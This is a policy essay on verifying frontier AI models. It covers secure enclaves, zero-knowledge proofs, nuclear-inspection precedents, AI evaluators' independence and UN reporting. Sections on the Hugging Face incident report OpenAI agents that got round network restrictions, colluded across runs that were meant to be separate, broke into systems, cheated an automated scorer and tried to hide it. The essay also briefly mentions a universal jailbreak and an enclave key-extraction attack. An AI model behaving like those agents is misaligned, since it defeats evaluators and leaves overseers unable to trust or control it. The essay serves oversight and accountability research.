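
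One way around this is a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The enclave can also prove to outsiders what software it is running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which the chip uses to derive a signing key, and publishes a certificate authenticating the key. When the enclave starts, it computes a hash of its software, the same kind of short fingerprint that Anthropic published for its withheld exploits, and signs the hash with that key.

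Trask and colleagues describe a procedure for using an enclave in a test, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree to run a test. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but gains no other special power over it.
2. Both ask for the enclave's signed hash. Each checks the manufacturer's certificate, makes sure that the reply is fresh, and compares the hash with the one it expects. Ideally, anyone can work out the expected hash by rebuilding the software from its published source code.
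3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side gives the other a mock version to practise on. This might be a fake model that accepts the right kind of input, or invented questions in the right format.
4. Each side submits its code, and each reviews and approves the other's. Either may black out passages that contain trade secrets. A checking program then confirms that the hidden passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
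5. The weights and the questions travel into the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave runs the code only once both sides have approved it.
6. The enclave releases the agreed results to whichever side the parties chose, or to both, and then shuts down.

The approval in the fourth step provides most of the protection. Encryption keeps out the machine's operator, but it would not stop a badly chosen program from printing the tester's questions on the developer's screen. The two sides are safe from each other only if they understand what the program does before they approve it.

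The procedure can in principle allow any level of access, since the approved code could send the model a list of questions or record its activations. The protection need not slow the model much. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after some changes to software and settings, models run almost as fast with the protection as without it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

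### What the two sides still have to trust

Enclaves reduce the number of parties a tester has to trust, but some remain, and the chip maker is the hardest to avoid. If its secrets leak, or if it mishandles the keys it uses for certificates, someone could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also closed, so nobody outside the company can rebuild and check them. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are hard to use against a particular victim because they are the same for every customer. That is some comfort to a tester worried about a developer, but less to a government worried about the country where the chip maker is based, which for the chips in these trials is the United States.

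Trask and colleagues also say that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break the protection, which seems too optimistic. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere showed that someone with physical access to a server could place a device costing less than $1,000 between the processor and its memory and extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including the keys used for attestation. The attack required no help from the manufacturers. Intel and AMD do not design their enclaves to resist physical attacks of this kind. A tester should therefore care who owns the building where the enclave runs and how closely anyone watches the people inside.

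Information can also escape without anyone breaking the encryption. One way is through a side channel, an indirect clue such as the time a computation takes or the pattern of traffic between machines. Large models run on many processors at once, and the timing of messages between those processors might reveal something about the model's design. The agreed results can also leak information. A tester allowed to take away unlimited activations may be able to reconstruct part of the model, so both sides need to agree on how much data leaves the enclave as well as what kind.

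Attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but the weights arrive afterwards as data, so attestation alone does not establish that the tested model is the one the public will use. A developer could supply a different version, deliberately or by mistake. Even an honest developer may continue to change a model after the tests, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can change significantly during a 20-day evaluation. To address this, the enclave could compute a hash of the weights and include it in the results. The developer would then have to prove that its public service runs weights with the same hash, perhaps by running the service in attested enclaves too. Even then, the public product would include filters, instructions and tools that were not part of the test, and these can make a model safer or more dangerous.

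### The trials so far

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, ran the first trial that joined two organisations in this way, with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's private models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave combined an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, with an AMD processor in Microsoft's cloud.

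With everyone on the same call, the partners took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the rest reading and approving code. Half an hour is not long, but the conditions were easy, because GPT-2's code was already public and the organisations had nothing at stake. The reviewers could also see the model's whole architecture, which Anthropic would probably not allow for its own models. Participants asked for something simpler to check, like the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection.

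Two years later, Google put real secrets into an enclave. The company announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), that two outside bodies had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side seeing the other's material. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs a well-known safety benchmark. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and hate speech. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

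The AVERI test ran on a single H100 in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor. Only AVERI could decrypt the prompts and the model's answers, and its staff judged the answers. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind saw neither prompts nor responses in either test, and the testers never saw the weights. This went well beyond the 2024 trial because the method had to protect a company's commercial model and questions the testers could not easily replace.

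Trask and colleagues disclose that the trial also fell short of the full procedure in several ways. Google's software for running Gemini includes proprietary parts, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Google told AVERI about this limit, and AVERI accepted it. Nobody outside Google could fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source, and Google's own service signed and checked the attestation.

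These gaps matter more because Google owned the model, ran the data centre, supplied part of the unseen software and vouched for the enclave. AVERI was trying to keep its prompts from Google but relied on Google for much of its assurance that they were safe. There is no sign that anything leaked, and Google had little reason to cheat in a demonstration. But a sceptical government would probably want a different company to run the machines and someone other than the developer to verify the attestation.

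Flash-Lite was also a fairly easy case. It is a small, cheap model from 2025 and was never Google's flagship, though Google calls it "frontier class". It fitted on one chip, whereas the largest models need many working together, and Trask and colleagues list extending the method to several chips as the next step. The technical report describes the method without giving the model's scores, and it was written by people from the organisations that ran the tests. The tests protected the questions better than an ordinary API would have, but like an API they gave AVERI and Singapore only black-box access to the model.

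Other groups have started work on deeper access. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes work by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on enclaves supplied by McCann-Sayles and Verma's own company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), on eight chips while a program from the UK institute copied out its activations. The protection slowed this by about a third, compared with 5–7% for ordinary use. Most of the extra delay arose because the program made the processor issue instructions one at a time, each over an encrypted link, and better software could probably reduce it. This demonstration again used an open model, whose weights did not need protecting.

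One proposed design would show testers a closed model's internal signals without giving them its weights. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* concludes that the underlying hardware is ready for production, but that someone still has to build and test the layer that would extract those signals safely. For now, a government that wants to study the internals of a flagship model will probably have to rely on the developer's machines or send people to the developer's offices.

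### Proving a result without revealing the model

Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need to trust a chip maker. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true while telling them nothing else. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. In a common illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend, who thinks they are identical, that they differ. He holds the balls behind his back, swaps them or leaves them as they were, and shows them again. You then say whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, with about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he has good reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red.

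The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to the model's weights, a string that binds it to those weights without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the developer computes a proof that the committed weights produced the answer. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. A developer could use this to show that it calculated a test score honestly, or that the model it offers to the public is the one that was tested. An enclave can also be used to show these things, but only to people who trust the chip.

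The main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs is the amount of computing they require. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. GLM-5.1 is more than fifty times that size. Even with the smaller model, proving the answers to a 10,000-question test at 15 minutes each would occupy one machine for more than three months. Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that zero-knowledge proofs and similar tools would probably have to become more efficient before testers could rely on them at scale. Today they can prove that a fairly large model carried out a particular computation correctly, but proving every answer in a long test of a flagship model still looks impractical.

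Faster computers would not remove two other limits. The developer computes the proof, so it normally has to see the questions, which means the method protects the weights but not the test. The proof can also establish that a model refused 9,150 of 10,000 requests, but people still have to decide whether those were the right requests and whether 850 failures are acceptable.

### Inspecting warheads without learning how to build them

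Arms control faced a similar problem long before AI. If a country promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead, inspectors will want to confirm that the object in the container is a warhead. But measuring it closely could reveal its design, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-armed states from helping others acquire such weapons. This might seem to exclude states without nuclear weapons from the inspection.

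In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, scientists from both countries designed procedures and equipment for verifying that a nuclear warhead had been dismantled. They rehearsed an inspection in Norway in June 2009 with the roles reversed, so that Norway played the nuclear-armed host and Britain played the inspector without nuclear weapons. They used a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead, and the exercise was observed by VERTIC, a non-governmental verification organisation.

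The two teams also built an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container, compares the measurement with an agreed standard, and shows only a green or a red light. The detailed measurement, which might reveal secrets, stays inside the device. The host may fear that the device secretly records the data, and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. The two countries therefore designed it jointly and kept the electronics simple enough for both to check. Inspectors can also pick one of several identical devices at random for the measurement and take another apart. Reviewing the code before an enclave runs serves much the same purpose, though a modern AI system has far more to check.

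*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, goes further by proposing a test in which the detectors never record the secret, so no device has to hide it. A beam of neutrons passes through an object and strikes an array of detectors behind it. Normally the pattern of counts would reveal information about a warhead's design, because dense parts block more neutrons. Before the test, however, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count equal to an agreed total minus the count a genuine warhead should produce. If the agreed total is 5,000 and 3,200 neutrons should reach a certain detector, the host loads it with 1,800. If the object is genuine, every detector ends up near 5,000 and the inspector sees a uniform picture. If someone has removed or replaced material, some totals come out wrong.

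The host might cheat by loading the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector compares the object with another warhead already accepted as genuine, and the host prepares a set of detectors for each. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object. A set loaded to suit the fake therefore has an even chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where the totals would reveal the mismatch. After five rounds, a cheating host would have about a 3% chance of going undetected. Glaser, Barak and Goldston tested the design in computer simulations, and a Princeton-led team later demonstrated the principle with real neutrons on small cubes of steel and aluminium. No arms-control treaty yet relies on the method.

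The method requires one warhead that everyone accepts as genuine, which inspectors might get by choosing a missile at random from those on active duty. Testers similarly need to know whether the AI model in an enclave is the one in public use, and a similar solution might partly work. They could send some of the same questions to the public service, at times they choose, and compare the answers. This would catch a crude substitution, although filters and randomness in the model's answers would make the comparison less reliable.

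The comparison with warheads is weaker in two other respects. The warhead test checks only whether two objects match, so the result can be shown as a red or green light. An AI test is usually meant to find out what a model can do, and nobody has a complete list of the possible answers. Also, a warhead is gone once it is dismantled, but a developer whose model fails a test may have copies of it on other machines.

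Even so, Norway's part in the project is a useful precedent for states that have no frontier models. Norway helped design the inspection and could judge for itself whether to trust the equipment, without learning how to build a bomb. AVERI, by comparison, accepted software that it could not fully inspect. If developers used enclave software that anyone could rebuild from source, a government in Nairobi or Oslo could have its own engineers check the hash. Trask and colleagues point out that a single party can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing a mismatch.

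## Who can inspect on behalf of those who may not look?

Someone in Nairobi who wants to know whether a new frontier model is safe will almost certainly never examine it herself. She depends on her government, which depends on the model's testers, who depend on the developer for access. The testers are a trusted intermediary, a body that sees protected evidence and reports its conclusions to people who may not see it. Economists call each of these relationships a principal–agent problem, in which one party gives a task to another and cannot fully observe how the other does it. A house buyer has the same problem with a surveyor. In frontier AI, the developer is like a seller who chooses the surveyor, decides which rooms to unlock and reads the report before the buyer does.

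This chain can break in several places. An intermediary that depends on the developer for money, or for permission to visit again, has a reason to be lenient. Its task may be so narrow that its report is accurate but of little use. A contract may forbid it to publish what it found, and its staff may hope for jobs at the company. It may also discover something alarming and have no duty to tell anyone. Kenya's government would face these problems even with an intermediary it had hired, and in practice it would probably rely on one that OpenAI or the British government had chosen.

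### The nuclear inspectors

For decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected on behalf of states that are not present. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let its inspectors check that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors visit sites, take samples and review footage from the agency's cameras. The agency's statute obliges them to report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states, most of which have no nuclear weapons, vote on whether a state has broken its obligations.

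On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board an assessment of Iran that members had requested the previous November. It covered several places where inspectors suspected undeclared nuclear work, and concluded that three of them had belonged to a secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s. On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost 20 years. All members, from the United States to Burkina Faso, had an equal vote. Diplomats at the closed meeting told reporters that 19 states voted in favour, 11 abstained and two did not vote, while Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against.

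Board members had detailed reports from Grossi, which named the sites, described the uranium particles that inspectors had found and explained why the agency did not believe Iran's account of them. The reports also put Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, at about 409 kg. Members would not normally see the inspectors' notes, the raw laboratory data or a plant's design details. The standard inspection agreement lets the agency give the Board only as much specific information about a state as the agency's duties require.

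The assessment did not support every conclusion a government might have wanted to draw. The agency reported no credible sign that Iran was still running a secret programme of the earlier kind, and Grossi told CNN a few days after the vote that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate fully and to account for its material. Members could judge that without knowing how to build a centrifuge, and the abstentions suggest they did not simply follow the agency.

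Iran objected that the agency had relied on forged documents supplied by Israel. The agency does use intelligence from member states, and some of this case began with it. In 2018 Israeli agents removed an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and Israel's prime minister publicly named another site, at Turquzabad. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found particles of processed uranium that Iran had not declared. A tip from an interested state is much less worrying when inspectors can test it themselves, as they did at Turquzabad. Documents about work that ended two decades earlier are harder to test, so Board members have to trust the agency's judgment of the source. Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote, which made it harder to persuade Iranians that the process was impartial. In July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency.

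AI inspectors would face the same difficulty if, say, an American company accused a Chinese competitor of hiding a dangerous model. They could act on the tip, but other states would want to know where it came from and whether the inspectors had confirmed it.

Two features of the IAEA protect it from the states it inspects. All its members must pay dues, so Iran could not stop an inspection of Iran by refusing to fund it. Inspectors also have a duty to report, so they cannot quietly agree with a government to leave something out. The protection is weaker for access. A state can reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the most experienced ones, although the Director General can take repeated refusals to the Board. The agency also cannot shut a plant, but the Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where five nuclear-armed states hold vetoes.

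### Who inspects AI companies

No body in AI combines the IAEA's duty to report with a vote by outside states. The bodies that examine frontier models differ mainly in who pays them and what they may publish.

| Body | Access | Funding | Freedom to publish | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers, often before release | British taxpayers | Publishes findings on named models | None |
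| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By voluntary agreement | US taxpayers | Some; the US government classifies its benchmarking of hacking ability | None of its own |
| METR | Negotiated case by case | Donations; takes free use of developers' models | Developers can redact confidential material | None |
| AVERI | Black-box, in its trial with Google | Donations | Described the trial's method without the model's scores | None |
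| Faculty, a commercial firm owned by Accenture | Anthropic has promised access like an employee's | Anthropic | Unsettled in early October 2026 | None |

Government institutes have public money, so they don't need a developer's funding, but they still need its cooperation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes the UK institute's test of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. After six hours of expert work, the testers found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards on almost any forbidden request. OpenAI claimed that it had fixed the problem and that other outsiders had confirmed the fix. The UK institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI released the model anyway, and the institute could not tell the British government whether the fault was still there on launch day.

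A government institute also answers to its own government. Hurel and colleagues note that the American centre's mandate shifted in 2025 towards national security, including possible backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems. That work may be useful, but a Chinese or Brazilian official has little reason to treat the centre's conclusions as neutral.

The non-profits are independent of governments and depend more on the companies' goodwill. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its report on GPT-5 before publication, a condition that it said applied to no other report on its site. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, said in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that evaluators know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up for their privileged access. Even without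 suppressing anything, an evaluator may choose a milder word or save a complaint for a private meeting.

A commercial auditor has the opposite problem, since it has plenty of other clients but may want to keep this one. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and that the two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess. Accountants have long had a similar conflict, but they work under professional standards and can lose their licences, while AI evaluators have no such system yet.

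People also move between AI companies and the organizations that evaluate them. Miles Brundage, who founded AVERI, used to advise OpenAI on policy. Someone with his background knows where to look, which is an advantage in a field this small. The incentive is more worrying in the other direction, when an evaluator's staff hope that the company they are evaluating will hire them or buy their firm.

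Even a fully independent evaluator has to work with immature methods. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model's behavior outside the settings tested. Unlike a nuclear inspector, who can weigh uranium, an AI evaluator often has to infer how a model will behave in situations where nobody has tested it.

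### Six days at OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face led to an unusually detailed public record of an outside inspection. OpenAI let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood into its offices to study how its agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe what they saw and the terms they worked under.

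OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. Six resembled questions that METR had earlier proposed for incidents of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' misconduct. The question was reasonable, though a yes would shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

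The researchers planned to spend two days on site. They had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the third visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a much simpler search. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

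Inspectors who rely on documents from the party they are inspecting have to ask what is missing. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check that other inspectors could copy. They could not use it to tell whether OpenAI's copy of the messages was complete, but they also looked for signs that agents had deleted or edited messages and thought it unlikely that agents had done so significantly.

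They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how an automated scorer would mark their work so that they could cheat it, and stealing answers seemed secondary. This independent account of the agents' motives was useful because OpenAI's engineers had been slow to understand the traffic.

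They could not question the internal model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication or confirm its claims. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. Related events in training since May and the agents' further intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July were also outside the scope.

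There was too much material for three people to read, so they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, with about $400,000 worth of free credits. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time. It had also taken part in the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a shorter summary, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. There is no sign that this distorted the findings. Still, inspectors who must use a company's own model to read its records depend on the company in a way that has no real parallel in nuclear inspection.

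OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the researchers' private report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stand by what they wrote, but admit that some judgment calls in the drafting were affected by their worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. Their admission shows that depending on a company for access can influence a report even when both sides behave well.

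A foreign government could rely on this investigation for a fairly detailed account of what the agents did during one week. It would learn much less about whether to let OpenAI continue running such tests, because the investigation did not cover the safeguards. The researchers also did not examine whether the incident was part of a pattern. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state attorney general alleges the incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim. But a state that sues can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents, whereas METR could only request them from OpenAI.

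### The embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, long before the lawsuit, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with employee-like access, so that they could watch training and talk to staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

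In the negotiations that followed, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and they discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it was seeking only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in its published principles, also asks for time to fix problems before an assessor makes them public. Such a delay is standard practice for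 software flaws, and it is sensible if it is short and fixed in advance.

In October OpenAI also dismissed three employees, saying they had breached its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to third parties. If so, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

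On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a non-profit research laboratory, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down.

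The terms for the other three are more informative. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. A separate rule covers conversations with staff. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours, but readers might never learn what the company declined to confirm.

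METR will study OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. In October, METR had said that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

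Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is admirably clear about the pilot's limits. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. They take no payment. OpenAI must approve each of them and will decide whether to grant any requests for more access. They will publish what they requested and what OpenAI refused. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but Transluce cannot publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal one, so the public might never read what Transluce found in a similar model.

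This is still less access than an employee has, as Transluce itself says. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. thezvi praises the choice of evaluators and is glad the work is happening, but he notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. That omission seems the most serious for a foreign government, because a release often depends on such commitments.

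### Whom the auditor answers to

Auditors who carry out voluntary audits are mostly accountable to the company they audit. In late September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR, the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". Reuters reports that the one-page accord does not specify how the reviews should work, and in practice Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. OpenAI has presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord. A company could probably comply with the accord's wording without any government reading the auditor's report.

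A law can give people outside the company access to an audit's findings even if the company pays for the audit. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. They would have had to publish a redacted copy of the audit report and let the state's attorney general see the full report on request. The auditor would still have had a commercial reason to please the developer, but a public official could have caught a dishonest redaction. California did pass SB 53, but its disclosure rule is weaker and largely leaves developers and evaluators to settle terms between themselves.

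Neither approach gives an auditor any duty to people in other countries. California's attorney general works for Californians, and if an audit showed that a model was dangerous mainly to hospitals in Kenya, SB 1047 would not have required anyone to tell the Kenyan government.

### Trusting an intermediary someone else appointed

A foreign state could get closer to the IAEA's arrangement through joint appointment. In commercial arbitration, each side can name one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. For AI, the developer or its home government might name one member of an inspection team, a group of other states might name another, and the two could agree on the leader. Double-blind testing like AVERI's trial with Google could then protect the weights and the test questions during parts of the inspection.

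In a bolder arrangement, Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear sites through ABACC, a joint agency the two rivals created in 1991. The post of secretary alternates between the two countries. Each has a reason to treat the other's inspectors decently, because its own will soon be working across the border. A state with no frontier developer cannot offer this reciprocity, so it would need other leverage, such as access to its market or the combined weight of many states.

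The developer's home government may also have good reasons to object to foreign inspectors. Hurel and colleagues list model theft, stolen credentials and access that continues after an evaluation ends among the risks of letting outsiders in, and they worry about exploitation by state-sponsored actors. An inspector chosen by a rival power would obviously raise these concerns. The US government has barred foreign nationals from even using two of Anthropic's models, so it would hardly welcome one into the company's training systems. A workable compromise might be for the other states to choose from a list of inspectors the host has already cleared. The host could strike out names for stated security reasons, but only before anyone knew which company or model would be inspected. Otherwise it could remove the most knowledgeable inspectors, as Iran did.

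Evaluators' funding should come from a source the developer cannot cut off. States could pay dues, as they do to the IAEA, or developers could pay a fixed levy into a common fund that assigns the evaluators. With a levy, the companies would pay for inspections but could not choose their own inspectors. It would also help settle who pays for this work, a question that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised with CNBC.

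The intermediary would then need a duty to report the same conclusions to every participating state at the same time. Otherwise, the home government would hear first and could negotiate over the wording. The report should also list each refusal of access and each redaction, as Transluce has promised to do, and a serious refusal should have a consequence. For example, states might agree to treat a safety claim as unproven if the developer blocked the test of it. After an incident, inspectors should be able to start work without an invitation. METR has called on companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, but companies can currently decline.

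The case for rotating inspectors is more mixed. European Union law generally makes banks, insurers and listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, though countries can allow longer, because auditors can become loyal to a client they know well. AI evaluators would probably need to rotate sooner, given how fast the companies change, and to wait before taking a job with a company they had inspected. OpenAI's protocols already provide for cooling-off periods. But Wijk and colleagues needed a second visit to clear up how OpenAI had assembled their data and a third to work with a fuller set, and a new team would have to start again. Very few people can do this work, which also makes rotation harder. Replacing part of the team each year would keep some of its knowledge and give states that had no say in the first appointments a chance to influence the next ones.

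## What can a government decide from a summary of the risks?

Most governments will only read a summary of what inspectors find, whatever access the inspectors get. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to write such summaries for every member state. When the Assembly approved the Panel's members in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres promised that the Panel would enable all states, whatever their technological capacity, "to engage on an equal footing" (Euronews, 2026).

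The Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus. It asks the Panel for an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. The Panel can also issue shorter thematic briefs on subjects of its choice. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the Secretary-General proposed 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants and the Assembly appointed them. No more than two share a nationality, and they serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

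The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. At the launch of its first report, a journalist from Al Jazeera asked why it had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa said the restriction made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. This division of labour seems sensible, since it is for governments to decide how much danger to accept. But it means a government with no technical staff receives the evidence without advice on what to do about it.

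### The July report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and presented it in July 2026 to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all states. The Panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Even governments with experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The Panel also reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. For example, a scam in East Africa might use a mobile money service and a local language.

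A Kenyan minister could use these findings to argue for a national testing institute, or for sharing one with neighbouring countries. They would help much less in deciding whether to object to a particular model, because the report surveys the whole field in broad terms.

Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on". The Panel adds that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. Readers can tell that some members would have gone further, or not as far, but they can't tell on which points. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that this smooths over disagreements the Panel has a mandate to document. They also point out that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own models but relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Both complaints are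 fair, though the second is hard to remedy while developers control most of the evidence.

### Where the September brief got its evidence

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The UN page for the brief lists its sources as disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. The main findings can be traced roughly as follows, where "misaligned" means pursuing a goal that conflicts with what the user intended.

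| Finding | Where it comes from | What a state could decide from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got round network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to stay separate and broke into parts of both companies' systems | The companies' disclosures and METR's investigation | To require developers to report such incidents |
| Agents cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it | Largely the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI supplied to METR's investigators | To ask for independent checks on test results |
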